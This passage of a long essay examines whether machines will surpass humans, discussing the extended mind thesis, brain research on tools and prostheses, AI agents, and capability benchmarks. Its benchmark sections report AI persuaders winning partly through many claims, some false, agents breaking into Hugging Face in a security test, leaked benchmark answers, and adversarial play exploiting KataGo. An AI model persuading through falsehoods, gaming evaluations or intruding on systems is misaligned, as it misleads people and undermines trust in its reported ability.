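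Clark also thinks that tools shape the brains that use them. Human brains stay highly adaptable through a long childhood, and children grow up surrounded by words and symbols, so he doubts that humans have a fixed nature with culture wrapped around it. *Natural Born Transhumans* (Pedace, Balmaceda and colleagues, 2020) further concludes that it is a mistake to think of technology as something external that people add to their biology. Clark accepts that some biological difference must explain why only humans surround themselves with tools on this scale, but he calls the nature of that difference largely unresolved.

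People have always depended on tools, but dependence alone doesn't make a tool part of its user, just as rain isn't part of the farmer who depends on it. Clark gives a reason to treat tools differently from rain, and it matters more now than when he wrote his essay. People have always adapted to their tools, but he argues that when tools also adapt to their users, the line between them becomes "flimsy". Mutual adaptation can't be enough by itself, because a good salesman and his customers adapt to each other but remain separate people with different interests.

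### What the brain does with a tool

Neuroscientists have looked for signs that the brain treats a tool as part of the body. In 1996, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from neurons in a brain area that combines touch and sight. Some of these neurons respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. According to *Body ownership and agency altered by an electromyographically controlled robotic arm*, the region in which a visible object could trigger the neurons expanded while the monkeys were using the rake, to include the whole rake or at least the space they could now reach.

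Merely holding the rake did not have this effect, and the same is true of people. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people held two golf clubs and had to say whether a vibration was on their thumb or index finger. A light at the end of a club distracted them more when it was on the same side as the hand that felt the vibration. When they crossed the clubs, so that the end of each club was on the opposite side from the hand controlling it, a light on the opposite side from the vibration distracted them more. This switch did not happen when they only held the clubs passively.

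These results fit the idea that the tool has become part of the arm, but the neurons may instead be responding to how far the animal can reach. An animal needs to keep track of what is within its reach, and a rake extends that range.

Luke Miller's experiments with rods provide more direct evidence. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*, he was playing with a curtain rod at home when he noticed that he could tell, without looking, where along its length it had hit something. *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (Miller, Montroni and colleagues, 2018) tested this in six experiments, most with ten people. Participants holding a wooden rod could accurately judge by touch where an object had contacted it.

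A rod has no nerves, so information about where it was hit has to reach the hand as vibration. A struck rod vibrates in several patterns at once, each with points where the rod stays still and points where it moves most. A blow sets off a pattern strongly at the points of most movement and not at all at the still points. Each location therefore produces its own mixture of patterns, which depends very little on the rod's material or how tightly someone grips it. In the last experiment, Miller and colleagues secretly gave people a rod with one half made only of soft foam, which vibrates unpredictably. They couldn't sense where the foam half was touched.

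Miller, Fabio and colleagues (2023), in *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools*, went on to ask whether the brain uses the same method for a rod as for an arm. People locate a touch on the forearm more precisely near the wrist or elbow than in the middle. One explanation is that the brain estimates the distance from each end and combines the two estimates, each of which is less reliable over longer distances. If the estimates have typical errors of *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the best way of combining them gives an error *σ*, where

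*σ*² = *σ*₁²*σ*₂² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rod is 80 centimetres long and each estimate is off by 1 centimetre plus a tenth of the distance from its end of the rod. In the middle, both estimates are off by 5 centimetres, and the combined error is about 3.5 centimetres. Ten centimetres from the handle, the errors are 2 and 8 centimetres, and the combined error is about 1.9 centimetres. Miller and colleagues found this pattern when they analysed how 38 people located touches on a rod: people were most precise near the ends.

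The ability extends to objects that aren't shaped like an arm. Longo et al. (2026) found that people holding a square board could locate a touch on it in both directions, well above chance. The brain thus seems able to reuse a method that evolved for the body on quite different objects, but using the same method for both does not make the object part of the body.

### Does a prosthetic hand become a hand?

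If any tool becomes part of the body, an artificial hand should. Many engineers have assumed that people will use a prosthesis more if their brain represents it as a hand. *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?* (Maimon-Mor and Makin, 2020) tested this on 32 people who were missing a hand, some since birth, and 24 people with two hands. They looked at pictures of hands, tools and two kinds of prostheses while a scanner measured activity in a visual area of the brain that responds to bodies. Cosmetic prostheses looked like hands, while active ones could grip, and many of these were hooks that looked more like tools.

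In people with two hands, cosmetic prostheses produced brain activity similar to that for hands, and active ones produced activity similar to that for tools, as one would expect from their appearance. In people missing a hand, however, the activity for one kind of prosthesis was more like the activity for the other kind than like that for hands or tools. Their brains seemed to have formed a separate category for prostheses.

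Twenty-six of them also saw pictures of their own prosthesis. Their brains represented it as less hand-like than two-handed people's brains represented a similar device, the opposite of what the engineers' assumption predicts. People who used a prosthesis more in daily life also had a more distinct category for prostheses, but the correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between people. Daily use had practically no correlation with how hand-like the representation was (−0.03).

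This evidence is limited because the participants looked at still pictures instead of using their prostheses, and areas that control movement might respond differently. Maimon-Mor and Makin also suggest that the brain may represent a prosthesis as a body part, but not as a hand. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* (2018) had earlier found that hand-selective visual areas were more active in people who relied more on a prosthesis. The two findings are compatible, since an area that mostly deals with hands can respond to a prosthesis without classifying it as a hand. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer use the prosthesis results to challenge the usual interpretation of Iriki's rake experiment, and they deny that using a tool makes the brain treat it as part of the body.

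These results count against the simple view that people absorb a tool until their brain no longer distinguishes it from the body. People can become skilled with an artificial hand and still represent it as a distinct kind of thing. Only about 45 per cent of people who have lost an arm choose to use a prosthesis regularly.

But the extended mind thesis does not depend on the results of such experiments. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of the job it does, whether or not it feels like part of his head. They would hold the same view even if a scan showed that his brain represented the notebook as an external object.

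### Connected to a mind, or part of it?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the argument for the extended mind rests on a fallacy. They restated their case in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Richard Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They joke that on Clark's view, a pencil can think that two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it. Two things can interact closely without one being part of the other or doing the same kind of thing. The heart sends blood to the kidneys, for example, but doesn't filter it. Similarly, when someone does a long multiplication on paper, their thoughts and the marks on the paper affect each other, but that doesn't show that the paper thinks or is part of their mind.

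Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. He argues that the neuron is a part because of what it contributes to the whole, and that the same is true of the notebook. This answers the joke, but the dispute is then about what sort of contribution counts. Adams and Aizawa hold that genuine thoughts have a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention. Clark doubts that every part of a mind has to meet this standard, since people can picture words or diagrams in their heads, and those also get their meaning from convention.

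Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that the same facts have a simpler explanation. He accepts that thinking depends very heavily on tools, but says it happens inside the organism. On this view, Otto has a poor memory and uses a good notebook to make up for it. Rupert adds that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it. A psychologist who put Inga's memory and Otto's notebook in one category would find little to say about the category as a whole.

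Clark answered him in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), arguing that an alien whose memory lacked the human quirks would still have a memory, so the quirks can't be essential to having one. Clark also used an experiment, which Tanton describes in *Extending the Transhuman Person* (2025), in which Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu asked people to program a simulated video recorder and varied how hard it was to look up the details of the programme. People used whichever source was quicker, the screen or their own memory. Clark asks why a theory of the mind should favour the brain's own resources if the brain itself doesn't.

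The experiment shows that people are impartial about where they get information, but Rupert could accept that. A shopper who always goes to whichever shop is nearest is impartial between shops, but the shops are not part of the shopper. Tanton quotes a similar comparison by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Human digestion depends on cooking, but nobody thinks a soup pot is part of anyone's stomach.

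Clark concedes that thinking is centred on the organism, even if it sometimes spreads beyond the skin, because the organism picks up the notebook and uses it. This makes his disagreement with Rupert less important to the question of supersession than it may seem. Both say that a person with a tool can do things the person could not do alone, and both put the person at the centre. They disagree about whether to call the tool part of the person's thinking or a support for it.

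### Search engines, chatbots and agents

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their conditions for most people. Smartphones have since made access easy almost everywhere. Constancy is harder to meet, because carrying a phone isn't enough. Otto consults his notebook before nearly every relevant decision, whereas people with phones often rely on memory or say they don't know. Trust varies with the question. Most people accept a shop's opening hours at once but compare several pages about a medical symptom.

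A search engine does worst on past endorsement, because people mostly use it to find things they have never seen. Dropping this condition, as Clark and Chalmers consider doing, would imply that someone who always uses and trusts a search engine already has beliefs about the phone number of every plumber in Paris, which is hard to accept. A file of one's own notes is a much better candidate than the web, because its owner accepted the notes before putting them there.

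A chatbot, a program that uses an LLM to hold a conversation, is even easier to consult, because people can ask questions in their own words. But it composes each answer when someone asks, rather than looking up a written entry, and it may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Until it answers, there may be no settled information for the user to have believed. If a chatbot stores facts that the user told it earlier, those facts are more like Otto's entries.

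The trust condition concerns only how readily a person accepts information, not whether they should. Oddly, this means that a gullible user who never checks a chatbot's answers comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful user does. In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark repeats that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, but says that people need to learn when to rely on an AI system's answers. Those who follow this advice will no longer trust the system automatically, so by the trust condition they move further from having an extended mind. Clark could reply that people also doubt their own memories at times, and check whether they locked the door. If so, automatic trust was too strict a condition even for Inga's memory.

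A chatbot may fit the Tetris half of the argument better than the half about beliefs. A writer who tries out an objection on a chatbot, sees a flaw in its reply and changes her own argument uses it much as a player uses the button. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work that falls between intentional creation, which the person directs from within, and processes that extend outside the person. The word is useful because a chatbot, unlike the button in Tetris, can supply part of the intention. Someone who sits down to write a polite letter of complaint may end up sending a threat of legal action that the program suggested.

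A company can also change a chatbot overnight without asking its users. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if the mind extends into the world, interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. If a chatbot is part of its users' minds, a software update is much more serious than people now think. Most people would probably reject the idea that the chatbot is part of them rather than accept that conclusion.

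An agent that works unsupervised is the weakest candidate for being part of its user. Suppose a user asks an agent in the evening to plan a conference, then goes to bed. By morning it has compared forty venues, negotiated prices and made a booking. She could read the record of what it did, but that might take all day, so access is poor. She endorsed the goal but none of the steps. She may trust the result, as she would trust a good travel agent. Constancy, which is about whether a person consults something before acting, doesn't really apply because the agent acts without consulting her.

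Clark and Chalmers describe an extended system as one in which a person and an object influence each other and jointly govern behaviour. Removing the object makes the system less capable, as removing part of the brain would. When an agent works on a user's conference overnight, it would do just as well without her. It is not contributing to her thinking, because she isn't thinking about the conference.

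But her own brain also works while she sleeps. Clark points out that nobody "uses" their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and that it does its job without supervision. So working unsupervised can't be enough to exclude something from a mind. The difference seems to be that the hippocampus strengthens memories that will guide only her thoughts, while the agent's bookings change the world whether or not she ever thinks about them, and the agent could do the same for a stranger a minute later. The case for calling an agent part of her mind would be stronger if it spent the night sorting her notes so that she could find them more easily.

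The argument for treating a tool as part of a person could also support treating a person as part of a machine. Paul Smart, in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017), notes that Clark calls the organism "currently the most active element" in extended thinking, and asks whether that has to remain so. Smart describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people contribute to its processing. An agent that asks someone to identify a blurred photograph before continuing its task is using that person much as Otto uses his notebook. Premise 2 gives no reason to prefer either description.

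### A tool that is part of you can't overtake you

Suppose a translator can translate four pages of a contract an hour by herself, and forty with a new program. If the program is part of her, she has become ten times as fast and nothing has surpassed her. But if her client starts sending contracts straight to the program, and it translates forty pages an hour without her, then it is no longer part of her and has surpassed her.

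The program is equally good in both cases, but its relation to the translator differs, and premise 2 is about that relation. As long as the premise applies to a machine, any improvement in the machine is an improvement in the person. Once the machine works without the person, it can surpass them, but the premise no longer applies to it. So the premise never helps to show that machines will surpass people. An argument that they will has to rest entirely on the record of what machines can do.

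A defender of the argument could answer that the program has surpassed the part of the translator that is inside her skull. That is true, and the comparison is fair, but it treats the skull as a boundary that premise 2 was supposed to rule out. The defender could also say that machines, which Butler described as external limbs, begin as parts of people and later become separate, but premise 2 gives no reason to expect that. Implants that link the brain to a computer would not settle the matter either way, since Clark and Chalmers accept that a slow connection can be good enough.

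The two possibilities overlap more than the example suggests. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Nell Wooden was part of her husband's memory, but she was also a separate person who was better at names than he was. Something can also be an extension of one person and not of another. When the client takes over the program, it may become an extension of the client. In that case the translator has lost her work to another person with a good tool, which has happened many times before. Machines surpass people in general, rather than helping some people outdo others, only where they do better alone than anyone can do using them.

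Premise 2 may support the claim that machines will replace people more than the claim that machines will surpass them. If people readily build tools into their thinking, they will come to depend on those tools and may let their own abilities decline. Tanton makes this point about mental arithmetic, which people have little reason to practise when they always have a calculator. Similarly, when the translator's client stops hiring her, she may no longer manage even four pages an hour without the program she has used for years.

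## In which domains have machines already passed humans?

Machines' record so far, which is premise 3 of the argument for supersession, is uneven. Machines have passed the best people at board games and at persuasion by text. In mathematics, they have gone from primary-school level to claims about famous open problems in about five years. The evidence is much weaker for long professional assignments, work that needs judgement, and physical work.

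### Board games

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. The gap has since become enormous. Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference *d* between two players' ratings. The weaker player should expect to win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, while the best engines are rated above 3600. A difference of about 720 means Carlsen should expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engine ratings come from games against other engines.

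Go took longer because it has too many possible positions for the search methods that worked in chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A year later it won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first.

Machines play chess better than people do. Klowden and Tao point out that people considered chess a good measure of intelligence until engines mastered it by mechanically exploring possible moves, and then largely gave up on it as a test. Critics call this moving the goalposts, though people may also have learned that good chess requires less general intelligence than they had assumed.

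### Mathematics

About five years ago, OpenAI gave simple word problems to an AI model and a group of children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60 per cent and the model 55, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could easily solve the same problems and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

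In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 contestants won. Neither model passed the best contestants, some of whom got full marks.

Research mathematics is different because nobody knows the answers in advance. Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that an AI system working alone still could not settle deep conjectures. By October, Mint was reporting that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred other open problems. OpenAI warns that the results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

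The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. Until mathematicians outside Anthropic have done so, it is safer to treat the result as a claim. Even if the proof holds up, Claude produced it with a person, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

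If even a fair share of these results are correct, machines have done mathematics that no person had managed, but that doesn't make them better at every part of it. Specialists also solve open problems every year, and some problems stay open mainly because few people have worked on them. Klowden and Tao also describe models that produce a correct, difficult proof and then make a mistake that mathematicians learn to avoid early in their training, such as saying that all odd numbers are prime.

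### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a machine can handle tasks it hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much.

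The result depends on how much computing a system may use. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the organisers' spending limit, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing.

The organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models scored below 5 per cent at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. That was higher than the average score of people who tried the puzzles, which was about 60 per cent. But the testers as a group could solve all of the puzzles, because the organisers had kept only those that at least two people had solved.

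### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13.

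Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. That let it fit about 37 checkable factual claims into a conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers restricted it. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying information quickly, some of it false, rather than from finding better words. Speed is still an advantage, but it doesn't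 show that machines understand people better than debaters do.

In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, there was no clear difference between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a fundraiser. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, so they did not compare AI systems with a trusted friend or a salesman in the room.

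### Forecasting and network attacks

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best LLM it had tested. Newer models may have closed the gap since then.

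Machines have produced impressive results in computer security, but there is no human score to compare them with. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. A fair comparison with people would require knowing how many a team of experts could find with the same time and money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Human hackers break into companies too, so the attack shows that agents are competent at hacking, but not that they are better than people.

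| Domain | What was measured | Human baseline | Machine result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Six-game match | Kasparov, world champion: 2½ points | Deep Blue: 3½ points | May 1997 |
| Go | Five-game match | Lee Sedol: 1 win | AlphaGo: 4 wins | March 2016 |
| School mathematics | Word problems, as told by Mint | Children aged 9–12: 60% | OpenAI model: 55% | About 2021 |
| Competition mathematics | International olympiad, out of 42 | Gold cut-off: 35; best students: 42 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind: 35 each | July 2025 |
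| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester: about 60% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% | February 2026 |
| Changing opinions | Points on a 100-point scale, from Hackenburg and colleagues | Elite debaters: 8.3 | About 13 | 2026 |
| Raising donations | Extra pence out of £1, from Hackenburg and colleagues | Professional fundraisers: 6.6 | 21.3 | 2026 |
| Forecasting | Brier score (lower is better) | Superforecasters: 0.081 | Best LLM: 0.101 | October 2025 |

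No single machine produced all these results, and even the newest general models have different strengths. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

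### How a high score can mislead

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who believe AGI is mathematically impossible, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that benchmark scores are poor evidence of ability. Much of their case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In each one, a model has to fix a fault in a piece of software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works.

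In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4 per cent), which is 16 per cent of the whole set. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

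Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct repairs make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith use both faults to cast doubt on what machines can do, but only the leaks support that conclusion. They also mention SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, compared with over 70 per cent on the older benchmark. The new problems were also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so leaks explain only part of the difference.

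Landgrebe and Smith describe a way to detect leaked test questions. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject isn't enough to work out which wrong answer an examiner chose, but some commercial models guessed it, so they had probably seen the questions before.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company tested twenty equally good versions, the highest score would be partly luck. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

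These problems affect results much less when there was no existing answer for the machine to memorise. Nobody could have leaked a proof of an open problem or the location of an unknown flaw in Firefox. A chess engine has to answer its opponent's actual moves, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion in real people, following a plan they had registered in advance. The results in chess and persuasion therefore stand, as do any new proofs that pass independent checks, but scores on public exams are much less reliable.

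### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

Even a program that beats the best players can have a serious weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The second program played badly enough that amateurs could beat it, but it won almost all its games against KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the group, learned the trick from its games. In Go, players try to surround each other's stones. Pelrine let the program surround a small group of his stones, then slowly surrounded the ring of stones the program had placed around them. The program seemed to misjudge groups that form a loop, and didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. In February 2023 Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program of this kind without a computer's help during play. A human expert would probably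 have noticed what he was doing, and would certainly have become suspicious after losing a few games the same way.

Later fixes stopped the original attack, but researchers trained new attackers that got past them. Machines have still surpassed people at Go in the ordinary sense, since they beat almost everyone who plays normally. But their average results are a poor guide to how they will do against someone looking for a weakness. That matters more when defending a bank's computers against criminals than when playing Go.

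### How long a task can machines complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares very different tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates this time for each task, often by timing someone, and then tests which tasks a model can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, regardless of how long the model takes.

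To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, and the model's 50 per cent horizon is *h*, its chance of success is roughly

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

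The trend is clearer than any one measurement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

Small changes in method can also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a statistical mistake had reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Many were security puzzles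 or exercises in training AI models, and companies deliberately train their systems to do such tasks.

### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check. Models do worse when nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" for every model a year earlier.

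One explanation is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to use for choosing a research topic, since finding out whether the choice was good may take years.

OpenAI's internal data shows a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour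 research tasks* (2026) adds that people often have to correct mistakes in work that looks finished.

Succeeding at about half of tasks that take a few hours is much less than succeeding at half of tasks that take a week. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Real assignments can also be vague or even impossible, and colleagues judge the whole result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

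Models also score low on tests of professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In another new benchmark, GDPx, models work in a simulated office for up to eight hours. One task starts midway through the purchase of a snack company, with about 2,000 files to search. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12 per cent of the work across eleven fields, and that nearly all models scored zero in law and finance. Some models refused certain requests because of safety filters, which lowered scores in fields such as biology, so not every failure there shows a lack of ability.

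Machines have passed experts on some long tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks. Hidden tests scored the results, so this was again work that a computer could check.

Understanding what someone wants can also be harder for a model than doing the work. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026, surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains. That could be true even if, as Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the model often struggles to work out what its user is asking for.

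### Reliability

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most professional work, such as accounting, so METR also reports an 80 per cent time horizon, which is much shorter. In the formula above, if *β* is 1 and the 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is only 4 hours. These figures are close to METR's for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, although METR gave 16 hours as a minimum. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

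Figures from real work are again lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure would be lower still without an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks.

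An average success rate also doesn't show whether a machine is reliable on particular tasks. A machine that succeeds half the time might always succeed at some tasks and always fail at the rest, in which case its owner can learn when to trust it, or it might have an even chance on every task, in which case its owner has to check everything.

Repeating the same question helps to distinguish random mistakes from predictable ones. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If Astra was equally likely to get every question right, its chance on each attempt was about 91 per cent, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If instead it always failed the other questions, its average was only 62.5 per cent, but its mistakes were predictable. *Google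 Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that checks whether models keep answering simple questions correctly when someone repeats or slightly rewords them.

### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, so these abilities feel effortless to us even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because they aren't very good at it.

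The paradox describes a pattern with exceptions. Machines became good at some visual tasks fairly early. In 2015 a Microsoft system sorted photographs into a thousand categories with an error rate of 3.6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person. The task required no movement, however, and the system could learn from more than a million labelled examples.

Robots have started to do useful work in factories. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. Whether the system is better than a person depends on how often workers on the same line make mistakes, how fast they sort and how much each mistake costs.

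Homes are harder for robots than factories because every kitchen is different and people keep moving things. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely operate the robot for chores it couldn't do on its own. Someone watching such a robot load a dishwasher might therefore be seeing the human operator's skill.

The difficulty of training robots may explain as much of this as evolution does. It is often easy to check whether a robot has succeeded, for example at putting a plate in a rack. But the robot has to practise with real plates, which it can break, or in a simulation that may not match a real kitchen, whereas a program can attempt a million proofs without breaking anything. Also, no collection of recorded hand movements is as large as the body of text from which LLMs learn.

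## Do those gains show that machines will pass humans in every domain?

These gains alone don't show that machines will pass humans in every domain. Machines have passed people in some domains but not others, and premise 4 of the argument for supersession is a forecast that improvement will continue until no domain is left. Its defenders cite machines' past victories, the physical nature of the brain, the lack of any known limit at the human level, and the prospect of machines that improve machines. These arguments make it likely that machines will surpass people at much more than they do now, but they don't show that machines will do so in every domain, and none gives a reliable date.

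### Induction from past victories

People have often wrongly predicted that machines would take a very long time to master a particular domain. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later.

A run of victories is better evidence about the next domain than about all the remaining ones. Suppose machines have won each of the *n* domains tried so far, and treat domains as random draws with an unknown chance of falling, where every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that the next domain falls. The chance that all of the next *m* domains fall is

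(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

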